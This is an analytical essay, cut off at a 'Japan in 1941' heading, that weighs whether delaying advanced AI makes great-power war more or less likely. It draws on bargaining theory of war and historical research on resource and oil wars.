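# Delaying Advanced AI and the Risk of Catastrophic War

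## The two arguments and the theory of war they rely on

Advanced AI is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at or above the level of human experts. The term covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them in nearly every field. Some researchers and campaigners want to slow or stop its development, usually because they fear that humans would lose control of it. Delay would also affect relations between states. Some people expect it to make a catastrophic war more likely, and others expect the opposite. A catastrophic war is one that kills tens of millions of people or more, which in practice means a war between great powers or a war with nuclear weapons.

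The question is becoming more pressing. Writing in late 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that AI agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. They say the United States and China are in the lead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that any one developer leads by a few months at most and finds it unclear which developer is ahead.

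### The two arguments

The scarcity argument runs as follows:

1. States go to war largely because they compete for scarce resources such as energy, food, water and minerals.
2. Advanced AI would make those resources abundant: their cost would fall a long way and stay low.
3. Delaying advanced AI therefore prolongs scarcity.
4. The danger of war over resources lasts as long as the scarcity does, so delay raises the risk of a catastrophic war.

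Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the engineer Eric Drexler both expect AI to bring abundance of this sort. Although Rendall and colleagues oppose a race to AGI, they accept that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict if AI speeds up growth enough. Bostrom mentions a gloomier variant, in which a pause causes a recession and people start to see the world as a fight over a fixed stock of goods.

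The race argument runs differently:

1. Rapid development of advanced AI shifts power between states, or makes leaders expect it to shift.
2. Leaders who fear a large and lasting loss of power may start a war while they still have a chance of winning it.
3. Delay slows the shift.
4. Delay therefore lowers the risk of a catastrophic war.

The strongest form of the fear is that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that AI could give anyone such a lead. They add that this may not matter much, because a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop the other side in time. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes a broader worry. Once AI automates research, military technology changes quickly, and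 some of the conditions that now keep the peace may disappear, such as a nuclear power's ability to retaliate after an attack.

Both arguments assume that delay postpones advanced AI. In the scarcity argument, the arrival of advanced AI removes a cause of war, while in the race argument it causes war. Both could be right. Waiting exposes the world to background risk, the yearly chance of war that accumulates while things stay as they are. Moving to advanced AI brings transition risk, a one-off chance of war caused by the change. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence involves a similar trade-off, with deaths from all causes in place of war. If both risks are real, deciding whether to delay requires comparing their sizes, and the answer depends a good deal on what kind of delay is available.

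### Kinds of delay

Delay, in the broad sense, is any slowing of advanced AI. Export limits on chips or taxes on data centres would count, even if governments adopted them for other reasons. Bostrom distinguishes three deliberate forms of delay.

A developer that reaches the threshold of AGI months before its competitors can use that time for extra precautions. This approach needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. The drawback is that a small lead leaves little time for them.

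A government can impose a moratorium, a rule that forbids development beyond some level. A moratorium can last much longer, perhaps longer than it should, and if it exempts national security, the work may move into the military. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that 64% of Americans polled by the institute wanted superintelligence held back until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They find that most critics object that a prohibition isn't feasible. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a moratorium in the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage, and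 noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a superintelligence programme worth more than $53 billion.

States can also agree on an international ban. If it covered every country and inspectors could verify it, no rival would gain an advantage from it. Bostrom worries that if enforcement were loose, development would continue in secret programmes or in states that refused to sign. He also describes a more modest agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

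### The bargaining model of war

The scarcity argument and the race argument each begin with a claim about why states fight. Political scientists often test such claims against the bargaining model of war, whose best-known statement is Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asks why states go to war when both sides know beforehand that they will lose soldiers and money. Both would do better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the fighting eventually produces. To explain a war, one therefore has to explain why they failed to agree.

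Suppose two states dispute an oil field worth 100. If they fight, the stronger state wins the field with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the stronger state and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one. The stronger state prefers any deal that gives it more than 50 to war. The weaker state prefers any deal that gives it more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for the stronger state. So both states prefer any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 to war.

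Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, the stronger state wins with probability *p*, and war costs the stronger state *a* and the weaker state *b*, then the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. It exists whenever fighting costs something.

The model rules out a very common explanation of war, that one side expected to gain more than it would lose. The stronger state in the example expects to win 60 at a cost of 10, but it would do better with a deal at 60, which brings the same oil without the cost of fighting. A bigger prize would not eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If the field were worth 1,000, with the same odds and costs, both would still prefer any deal that gave the stronger state between 590 and 610. But the range would shrink from a fifth of the prize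 to a fiftieth, leaving the negotiators much less room for error.

Fearon's argument so far assumes that leaders understand there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently, that they don't like gambling with the survival of their state, and that the prize is divisible. He also treats each state as a single rational actor, which leaves out leaders who gain from war while others bear the losses, and leaders who act irrationally. Fearon regards both as important in practice, so the model is a baseline and doesn't cover every cause of war.

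### Why deals fail

Private information can keep states from finding the bargaining range. Each government knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that its rival does not. Suppose the stronger state puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while the other state puts its own chance at 0.6. The stronger state will then accept no less than 70 and the other no less than 50, but there is only 100 to divide. An honest exchange of information would solve the problem, but each side can get a better deal by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

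Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would have dismissed an unsupported claim of strength, and proving it would have meant revealing how Japan planned to win.

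War can follow even when both sides agree about their relative strength. In the oil field example, the stronger state might not know whether war would cost its rival 10 or 30. It can safely demand 70. If it demands 90, a rival with high costs will give in, but a rival with low costs will fight, and war leaves the stronger state with 50 on average. Demanding 90 therefore has the higher expected value whenever high costs are more likely than low ones, so a rational government may knowingly accept a chance of war.

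In a commitment problem, both sides can see a good deal, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it, and no authority above them enforces treaties. A large advantage in striking first can create this problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If the stronger state wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when its rival does, it will want at least 65 to stay at peace, and its rival will concede at most 55, so no deal satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range and make other problems harder to solve.

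Shifting power can lead to preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Even if the rising state sincerely promises moderation, its rival can foresee that it will be able to get more once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the European great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, not a war of conquest. In 1914, fear of growing Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war.

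A similar problem arises when the territory or other prize in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, in large part because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. War followed, although both governments had wanted to avoid it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces all these cases to one mechanism, in which bargaining breaks down because power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

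The last possible explanation for war is that the prize can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the throne of Spain, which two princes could not share. Fearon gives this explanation little weight because states can usually offer money or concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell doesn't think it is a separate explanation, because two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize. In the example, a draw at odds of 60 to 40 would be worth 60 to one state and 40 to the other, compared with the 50 and 30 they could expect from war. If they fight anyway, it is because the loser might not honour the draw, which is a commitment problem.

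None of this predicts when a war will start. Fearon concedes that private information and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of world politics. Erik Gartzke goes further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is almost like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads.

### Where the theory strains each argument

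If Fearon is right, the weakest part of the scarcity argument is its opening claim that scarcity causes war. Two states that want the same oil have something to quarrel about, but they also have a bargaining range, and oil is easy to divide. They can share the field or the revenue, or one can buy from the other. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain why these deals would fail.

Scarcity makes the prize more valuable relative to the cost of fighting, which leaves less room for error in bargaining. Abundance would do the reverse: if the value of the oil field fell from 100 to 40 and the cost of fighting stayed the same, the bargaining range would widen from a fifth of the prize to half of it. A resource can also give its owner lasting leverage. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait as an attempt to stop Iraq from using oil to gain such leverage over the American economy. But on that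 reading the war came from a commitment problem, and oil happened to be the source of power. Cheap energy might remove the problem, or states might find the same leverage in something else.

The race argument starts from a better-supported premise, because Fearon and Powell identify large shifts in power as a cause of war. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies their reasoning to AI. If a country could guarantee that it would share the wealth from superintelligence and leave its rivals alone, they would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. The danger is that it cannot give this guarantee. But nuclear war is so destructive that a shift in power would have to be enormous to be worth fighting over.

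The claim that delay slows the shift is more doubtful. In Powell's account, war depends on how much power shifts in each period, not on when the shift starts. A pause that delays a sudden jump by ten years without making it smaller only postpones the danger. The form of the delay matters too. A leader that uses up its lead lets its rival catch up, which may calm the rival. A moratorium in one country could start a new shift in favour of another. An international ban would hold the balance steady only while each government believed that the others were complying, and it could fail for the same reasons as any other deal. Satellites can show how big a data centre is, as Delaney points out, but it is far harder to tell from outside what is running in it. A state that cheated all the way to superintelligence might by then be too strong for anyone to punish.

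## Why a shortage of resources might lead states to fight

A shortage makes a resource more valuable, but according to the bargaining model, both sides would still do better to trade than to fight. Liberal theorists of international relations add that trading partners would lose the gains from trade if they fought.

The main theories of resource wars give different explanations of why a deal falls through, and they also disagree about what plenty would change.

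### The rising value of a dwindling stock

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) models two countries. One owns a finite stock of a resource such as oil. The other has none, so it buys some every year with other goods. The buyer can also arm and invade. If it invades, it captures a share of the remaining stock that grows with its spending on arms, and the fighting destroys the rest.

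As the stock runs down, the buyer may become more or less tempted to invade, depending on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. Suppose a country imports 100 barrels of oil a year at a price of 1 per barrel, and depletion then halves the supply. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price has to rise to 4 before buyers cut their purchases to 50 barrels, so the import bill doubles to 200. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises only to about 1.4, and the bill falls to 71.

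The bill matters because conquest would end it. In the simplest version of the model, a fixed amount of spending on arms captures the whole stock. The invader then uses the resource at the same pace as it would have in peacetime, but no longer pays for it. Its gain from war is

*K* × *e*^(1 − 1/*σ*) − *L*

where *e* is the remaining stock, *σ* is the elasticity, *L* is the cost of the arms, and *K* is a constant that depends on the elasticity and on how much the country values the future. Everything before the minus sign is the present value of the payments that the invader avoids. With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the gain grows without limit as the stock shrinks, and war eventually pays however much the arms cost. With an elasticity of 2 the exponent is 0.5, and the temptation fades. Acemoglu and colleagues consider inelastic demand, an elasticity below 1, the realistic case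 for many resources. They cite estimates for oil of 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run.

The sellers would lose everything in an invasion, but they can't head it off, because in a competitive market each firm is too small to affect either the price or the chance of war. If the firms expect an invasion in ten years, each will want to sell all its oil before then. Faster extraction brings the scarcity forward, and the invasion with it, so the firms hurry even more. The paper calls this the "unraveling of peace". If nothing limits the speed of extraction, war breaks out at the very start or never. If there is a limit, firms pump as fast as they can and war still comes eventually. It makes no difference how terrible the war would be for the resource-rich country. The buyer might also be better off if it could promise never to invade, but nothing would hold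 it to the promise, which is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon and Powell describe.

The resource-rich country's government can do better by controlling sales. It can slow extraction and offer terms just good enough to keep the buyer from attacking, which works if war would do the seller enough harm. But the seller cannot commit itself to good terms in future years, so the buyer has to keep arming to get them, and the seller in effect pays for those arms through its concessions. If this becomes too expensive, the seller may prefer war, even in some cases where a competitive market would have kept the peace. Leasing the oil fields to the buyer might help, but the owner could later nationalise them.

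In the model, even a buyer with inelastic demand will keep buying rather than invade if an invasion would destroy enough of the stock. An owner with nuclear weapons could presumably cause that much destruction, so the model fits attacks on weak producers better than wars between great powers. Acemoglu and colleagues extend it to several importers who arm against one another, and find that more competition leads to more arms. But they assume that any attack draws in all the importers, so the extension doesn't explain how a local war would become a world war.

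The model also assumes that buyers will pay almost any price for the last few barrels, which would not be true if they had a substitute. The paper mentions nuclear power, coal and green technologies as possible substitutes but leaves the analysis to others. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, if a substitute becomes available at a price of 2 for the equivalent of a barrel, depletion can push the price of oil up to 2 but no higher. The bill for foreign oil peaks at about 141, when the country imports 71 barrels, then falls as the substitute replaces oil, to 100 for 50 barrels and 50 for 25. If seizing and holding the oil fields costs the equivalent of 150 a year, war never becomes worthwhile with the substitute, whereas without it war becomes worthwhile well before imports fall to 50 barrels.

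In this example the substitute costs twice as much as oil did at the start. It can remove the incentive for war just by keeping the price from rising much further. This helps the scarcity argument, since a modest technical advance might be enough to prevent a war. But a modest advance may well come from ordinary engineering, which weakens the case against delaying advanced AI.

Finding more of the resource can lead to war when demand is elastic, because a bigger stock is then worth more in total. In the model, a large enough stock brings war at once, while a small one brings permanent peace. If a substitute seems close, buyers have less reason to fight over oil that will soon lose much of its value, and sellers have reason to sell quickly. If the substitute then arrives late, the world could have less oil left than if nobody had expected it.

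### Fear of being cut off

States may also fight over a plentiful resource if they expect someone to deny it to them. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argues that leaders' expectations of future trade matter more to whether they go to war than their current level of trade. Liberal theorists think trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists, who hold that states must put their security first, think trade makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they depend on. Copeland's theory allows for both outcomes. Leaders who expect trade to flourish will keep the peace even if they trade little now, while those who expect an embargo may consider war even when trade is booming.

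McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) debate the book with Copeland in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, where he illustrates how he measures dependence on trade. A country with a GDP of 100 opens up to trade and grows to 110. Its industries now rely on imports, so if its partner cuts it off, its GDP falls to 85. Copeland counts the whole drop of 25 as the country's dependence. He says liberals count only the 10 it gained from trade, and realists count only the 15 it would fall below its original GDP.

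Suppose its leaders believe that a war to seize the supplies would leave GDP at 92 after costs. Waiting would leave it at 110 if trade continues and 85 if it stops. Waiting is better if they think the chance of continued trade is above 28 percent. A hostile speech or a new export control could push their estimate below that figure, even if their oil imports have not fallen.

The bargaining model suggests that a trading partner should simply reassure a state that worries about its supplies. Copeland answers that the state's efforts to become more secure can make it less secure. The state may extend its control over the regions its supplies come from. This alarms its trading partners, who restrict trade, which confirms the original fear. He calls this a trade-security spiral. His later book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, describes American leaders struggling with the same dilemma. They wanted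 to control access to vital goods but worried about provoking a breakdown in trade.

The reviewer Patrick Shea objects that a country can adjust to an embargo and return to a GDP of 100. Copeland replies that this helps little if its rivals have reached 115, 120 or 130 in the meantime. His reply depends on his assumption that leaders care only about national security, which makes relative power all-important. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, doubts that domestic politics can be left out so easily, because it determines who gets to make the decision. He suggests that a different group of Japanese leaders in 1941 might not have chosen war. This seems right, and it means the same expectations about trade could lead one government to war and another to compromise.

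*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) presents a model in which stronger states can limit how well a weaker state invests its own resources, and the weaker state may prefer war even if it is growing. This shortage is also political, so a larger world supply of resources might not relieve it.

Producing plenty at home would remove much of the fear that Copeland describes. If the country in his example could make a good substitute itself, an embargo might reduce its GDP only to 105, and a war that left it with 92 would make no sense. But a self-sufficient country also has less trade for a war to interrupt, so it has less to lose if it has other reasons to fight, such as a territorial claim or a fear of its neighbour's growing power. In this theory, whether plenty favours peace therefore depends on whether fear of an embargo or the wish to protect trade was the stronger influence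 before.

### Breakdown within states

A shortage can also cause violence inside a country. *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (Homer-Dixon, 1994) reports on a project in which thirty researchers studied renewable resources, mainly cropland, water, forests and fish, and found little evidence that states go to war over them. One reason Homer-Dixon gives is that oil and ores supply factories and armies directly, while captured farmland takes years to bring any benefit. The other is that the countries that depend most on renewable resources are usually too poor to attack anyone. He considers river water the most likely exception, especially where a strong country downstream depends on a river that a weaker neighbour controls.

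Homer-Dixon finds much more violence within poor countries. He attributes scarcity to three causes: people use up or degrade a resource, the population grows, or a few people take most of the supply. These often reinforce one another. When land becomes scarce, powerful groups may rewrite the law to take the best of it. Poor families then move to steep hillsides or dry land, where farming soon ruins the soil. The government has to pay for dams, irrigation and food subsidies just as its tax revenue falls. Grievances grow while the state loses its ability to address them or keep order. Homer-Dixon thinks serious revolt requires both grievance and opportunity, and he acknowledges that poverty alone is not clearly correlated with conflict.

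Much more would have to happen for local unrest to lead to a catastrophic war. Homer-Dixon suggested that some governments might respond to unrest by becoming authoritarian and militarised, and then attack their neighbours to distract from problems at home. He named Indonesia and perhaps Nigeria as candidates, and warned that environmental pressures might break China apart. China has held together, and Indonesia and Nigeria moved to elected government around the end of the 1990s. These are only three cases, but they give little reason to think that local scarcity often leads to war between major powers.

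Critics also question the theory itself. Gleditsch (1998), in *Armed Conflict and the Environment*, complains that the field has produced much controversy and little systematic study. He also objects to the breadth of Homer-Dixon's definition of scarcity, which the Toronto researchers defended in a reply published by the Environmental Change & Security Project (2000). The dispute matters here because the definition covers some kinds of scarcity that more supply would not cure. If an elite seizes half the farmland, the peasants suffer a shortage although the country has as much land as before, and better seeds might only make the seized land more profitable.

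Nancy Peluso and Michael Watts go further, accusing Homer-Dixon and others of treating the link from scarcity to violence as automatic, according to a summary from the Wilson Center. This accusation fits poorly with his case studies, which list many political and cultural conditions. But the case studies do support the more moderate view that institutions matter most. For example, he reports that a communist insurgency in the Philippines weakened after President Marcos left office, although life in the countryside had hardly improved. He attributes this to the elected government's greater legitimacy and the rebel leaders' rigid ideology.

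Other critics argue that conflict often comes from a local abundance of something scarce in the rest of the world, particularly if armed men can easily take it and sell it. Rebels need money, and they can't raise much from eroded hillsides, but diamonds, oil and valuable timber can pay for weapons and reward the winner.

Homer-Dixon's remedy for scarcity is what he calls ingenuity. Societies need technical ingenuity to develop inventions such as drought-resistant grain, and social ingenuity to build the markets, courts and research institutes that get those inventions made and used. He thinks the social kind usually has to come first. If so, advanced AI could supply many inventions and still do little for a country whose government can't enforce land titles.

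### Higher wages and richer prizes

Wealth affects the incentive to fight in two opposite ways, which helps explain the disagreement over scarcity and abundance. Higher wages make people less willing to give up their jobs to become soldiers or rebels, which economists call the opportunity-cost effect. But a more valuable mine, oil field or treasury gives them more to fight for, which is the prize effect.

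Suppose 1,000 people are thinking of spending a year trying to capture a mine. They have a 50 percent chance of success, and for simplicity the only cost is the wages they give up.

| | Value of the mine | Yearly wage | Expected prize | Wages given up | Net gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 million | 2,000 | 1.5 million | 2 million | −0.5 million |
| Mine doubles in value | 6 million | 2,000 | 3 million | 2 million | +1 million |
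| Wages double | 3 million | 4,000 | 1.5 million | 4 million | −2.5 million |
| Both double | 6 million | 4,000 | 3 million | 4 million | −1 million |

At first, the group stays at work. They fight if only the mine becomes more valuable, and become much less likely to fight if only wages rise. If both double, their decision stays the same because it depends on the mine's value relative to wages. Economic growth that raises everything in proportion therefore doesn't affect whether fighting is worthwhile. Even when it is, the owner could offer the group a share of the mine's income, so violence still requires a reason for them to reject or distrust the offer.

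Both effects appear in Homer-Dixon's cases. In the Philippines, average real wages fell by about a third between the early 1950s and 1980, and insurgents found recruits among landless labourers. Along the Senegal River, the expectation of new dams, which were meant to relieve food shortages, sharply raised the value of land that farmers would soon be able to irrigate. Mauritania's elite changed the law to take that land from black farmers, and the government expelled some 70,000 people during the violence of 1989.

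War between states destroys trade and industry, in addition to the cost of soldiers' wages, so a rich state has more to lose, and its rival knows this. In the earlier oil field example, a weaker state that would lose 10 in a war concedes at most 70, but one that has grown richer and would lose 30 concedes up to 90. The stronger state therefore has more reason to make threats, and it may demand too much if it overestimates its rival's fear of war. Copeland describes this as a recognised flaw in the liberal argument, since a high cost of war restrains one side but may embolden the other. *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (Benson, Smith and Dong, 2024) likewise finds that economic dependence gives one state leverage over another, and that this leverage can create incentives for war.

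### When plenty should reduce war

Abundance makes war less likely only if it lowers the value of what one state can take from another. Cheap energy that any country can produce at home would do this, as would a good substitute for a rare mineral. An invention that makes a particular river valley or ore deposit more productive could make war more likely, unless the owner can defend the valley or deposit or other people's incomes rise just as fast.

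States also have to trust that the supply will last. If one country controls the machines or software that make goods abundant, its customers may fear an embargo as much as oil importers do now. Within poor countries, the gains have to reach the people whom rebels would otherwise recruit, and the government has to be able to collect taxes and settle land disputes. Cheap goods alone don't guarantee either. If machines produced the goods and wages fell, people would give up less income by joining a rebellion.

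The transition away from oil could also lead to war, because a country that depends on oil exports would lose income and power as substitutes spread. If it expected this decline, it might start a preventive war while it could still pay for an army.

The theories best support the scarcity argument when demand for a resource is inelastic, its supply is shrinking, no substitute is in sight, and its owner is too weak to defend it. The temptation to attack then grows every year, so a longer delay would add more risk than it would if the yearly chance of war were constant. If solar power, recycling or ordinary research can supply a substitute in time, delaying advanced AI would prolong the danger much less.

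## What past wars show about resources as a cause

Theory can explain how a shortage might lead states to fight, but learning how often it has requires historical evidence. Researchers have counted the motives behind past wars, mapped the world's oil fields and read captured government files. They disagree partly because they have tried to measure different things.

### Motives and issues

In *The Past and Future of War* (Lebow, 2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studies the wars since 1648 that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved a great power or a rising one. He counts 94, out of about 150 wars between states in that period. He identifies who started each war and uses histories and documents to judge why.

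| Motive | What Lebow includes | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Rank and recognition among states | 62 |
| Security | Fear for territory, independence or the regime | 19 |
| Revenge | Mostly attempts to regain lost territory | 11 |
| Interest | Policies meant to increase wealth | 8 |
| Other | Domestic politics, colonial rebellions, Hitler's wars of aggression | 7 |

The numbers add up to 107 because some wars had more than one motive. By this count, the pursuit of wealth helped cause about one war in twelve. Even in the clearest case, the British and French takeover of Egypt in 1882, Lebow thinks standing was an important secondary motive.

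Lebow's findings could be biased towards his own theory that states fight mainly for standing, although he says he favoured other motives wherever he could. For example, he believes standing was the main motive of German and Austrian leaders in 1914, but he gives security equal weight because many scholars prefer that explanation.

Lebow's narrow definition of interest is a bigger problem for testing the scarcity argument. If a state attacks because it fears losing its oil supply, as in Copeland's theory, Lebow counts the motive as security. He also puts Hitler's wars under "other", although Germany wanted farmland in the east. Counting all 19 security wars as resource wars would raise the total to at most 27 of 94, or 29 percent. That count is much too high, since the security wars include the attacks by European monarchies on revolutionary France, but it still leaves out Hitler's wars,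 which killed more people than any others on the list.

Kalevi Holsti's *Peace and War* (1991), which covers 177 wars and armed interventions between 1648 and 1989, identifies territory as a prominent issue. Holsti counted the issues at stake, while Lebow counted why leaders cared about them, so their counts can differ widely without either being wrong. When Austria went to war to take back land that Prussia had seized, the issue was territory, but the motive, on Lebow's coding, was revenge. The United States gained Puerto Rico and the Philippines from its 1898 war with Spain, but Lebow attributes that war to standing and security.

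Whether territory counts as a resource depends on why a state wants it. Land can provide food, minerals and taxes, but a government may also want a mountain pass, a holy city or a region where its own people live. Abundance would reduce the economic value of land but have little effect on these other motives. Economic and other motives are hard to separate in older wars, because before 1900 most great powers got most of their income from farming, and a king who wanted glory needed land to pay for his army. Frederick the Great spent about three quarters of Prussia's income on the military. Lebow's figures may therefore understate how much resources mattered as a means to standing.

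Most of the wars for wealth took place in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, attributes their decline to a change in economic thinking. Leaders used to believe that the world contained a fixed amount of wealth, so one state could gain only if another lost. Once they learned that trade, machines and the division of labour could create more, they largely stopped fighting over it. He thinks new ideas mattered more than new material conditions, which is hard to prove because industry was making their countries much richer at the same time. If he is right, leaders who expected AI to bring abundance might become less willing to fight even before it arrived, and Bostrom's worry that a pause could revive the belief in fixed wealth would be more plausible.

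### Oil fields near borders

In *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013) look at where the oil is so that they don't have to judge what leaders wanted. An army can seize and hold an oil field just across the border more easily than one deep inside the neighbouring country. If states fight for oil, they should clash more often with neighbours whose oil is close to the border.

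The study covers 606 pairs of countries that share a border or have no more than 400 miles of water between them. Its main measure of conflict runs from 1946 to 2001 and counts any year in which the two countries used force, from a blockade or a border clash up to full war. The average risk of conflict for a pair is 5.7 percent a year. The risk is 3.1 percent when neither country has oil and 11.6 percent when only one does and its oil is at the border. If that country's nearest oil field is instead 100 km from the border, the estimates imply a risk of about 6 percent. When both countries have oil, the risk is 8.6 percent if one country's oil is at the border and the other's is far away, but 4.1 percent if both countries' oil is the same moderate distance from the border.

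Oil might also lead to conflict by paying for weapons, but then its distance from the border shouldn't matter. Caselli and colleagues find little evidence that the total amount of oil affects conflict once they allow for income and military strength. They also compare each country's relations with its various neighbours, so the effect of distance doesn't simply reflect some countries fighting more than others. The effect holds when they leave out Israel, and when they look only at oil discovered after the border was fixed.

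The researchers are less able to rule out the possibility that their results reflect old quarrels between particular neighbours that happen to have oil nearby. The best test would follow the same two countries before and after an oil discovery. There were too few discoveries and border changes to do this reliably, and most of the results lose statistical significance when the researchers try it.

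Most of the conflict in the data is minor. The average risk of a war with at least 1,000 deaths is 0.4 percent a year, rising to 2.6 percent when only one country has oil and that oil lies at the border. This is a large relative increase, but such wars remain rare. The study provides stronger evidence that oil within easy reach attracts attacks than that scarcity leads to them. Its theory has implications for how oil prices affect conflict, but the study lacked suitable data to test them.

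### How often states fight for oil

In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding studies individual conflicts and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. She reports that countries fought 180 times between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained oil or gas, or that they thought did. The conflicts range from brief airspace violations to the two world wars. She finds no clear case of what she calls a classic oil war, a severe conflict that a state starts mainly to obtain oil.

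She classes more than 85 percent of the 180 conflicts as "red herrings", in which countries fought on oil-rich land for other reasons. About twenty are "oil spats", brief and mostly bloodless clashes between countries that were already hostile, such as Greece and Turkey. A few are "oil campaigns", attacks on oil fields during a war that had begun over something else. The last, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, is an "oil gambit".

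Meierding argues that states avoid oil wars because conquest is a bad way to get oil. The invasion may wreck the wells and pipelines, the local population may resist, other countries may impose sanctions or send troops, and foreign oil companies may refuse to invest. Buying oil is nearly always cheaper. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of her book *The Oil Wars Myth*, adds that states avoided such wars both when oil cost less than $10 a barrel and when it cost more than $145. She therefore doesn't expect falling demand for oil to bring more peace. If she is right, cheap energy from AI can't prevent oil wars either, because states were not going to fight them anyway.

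Meierding doubts that oil is unusual in this respect. She cites research by Aaron Wolf, who found that states fought no wars over water between 1918 and 1994 and had only seven skirmishes. But European empires did fight for gold, spices, salt and iron between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Meierding thinks oil became valuable too late for such wars, when nationalism and new norms against conquest were already making resources harder to seize. This explanation is less reassuring about the future, since norms can weaken. She also warns that leaders who expect others to grab resources may restrict trade to protect themselves, and so bring about the wars they fear.

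Karam, Ashford and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-4*, debate the book with Meierding. Emma Ashford accepts that oil wars are rare but thinks Meierding's categories exclude some of them by definition. The spats don't count as oil wars because too few people died, and the campaigns don't count because another war was already under way. Jeff Colgan agrees that people exaggerate how willing states are to fight for oil, but objects that a war can have several causes and still be partly about oil. Meierding replies that oil can contribute to a conflict, but claims that, with one possible exception, it has never been the main reason for starting a war.

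Her findings fit with those of Caselli and colleagues if oil mostly causes small clashes. The two methods may also detect different things. Oil near a border could make a quarrel more likely to turn violent even if no leader recorded it as the reason, and a historian reading the documents would miss it. A statistician, though, can mistake an old border dispute for a fight over oil. Meierding's method is probably more reliable for severe wars, where leaders leave more evidence of their motives and the statistics rest on very few cases.

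### Oil income and aggressive governments

In *Petro-Aggression*, Colgan argues that oil does cause wars, but mostly through its effects on the countries that sell it. He defines a petrostate as a country that earns at least 10 percent of its GDP from net oil exports. Between 1945 and 2001, petrostates averaged 0.69 military disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other states. They were targets 30 percent more often than other states and attackers almost twice as often. If countries fought mainly to acquire oil, one would expect petrostates to be targets more than attackers.

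He argues that oil income frees leaders from domestic control. A government that can buy off its opponents is less likely to lose power after a failed war, so its leader can take bigger risks. This matters most after a revolution, which tends to bring ambitious risk-takers to power and remove the institutions that might restrain them. Some states with large oil revenues, including Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Nigeria, have had comparatively peaceful foreign relations.

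It is unclear whether petrostates in general are unusually aggressive. In *Pax Petrolica?*, Jang and Smith argue that the Iran–Iraq War alone accounts for the apparent link between oil and aggression, and that the data better support a "petro-peace". Colgan responds in *Oil and War* (2021). Caselli and colleagues find that countries with oil are less likely to be the attackers, but they study only neighbouring countries and use different statistical controls.

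If Colgan is right, these governments are dangerous because they have plenty of money and don't depend on taxpayers for it, not because of scarcity. A cheap substitute for oil would reduce that income, but any new source of wealth that a ruler could control as easily would have the same effect as oil.

Colgan has also estimated that between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 had some connection with oil. This need not contradict Meierding's figure, because it covers eight mechanisms, and the seizure of oil reserves is only one of them. Others include aggression by petrostates, civil wars that spread abroad and oil money that finances insurgents. Abundance would affect these mechanisms in different ways, so Colgan's estimate doesn't measure the share of wars that abundance could prevent.

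### Japan in 1941

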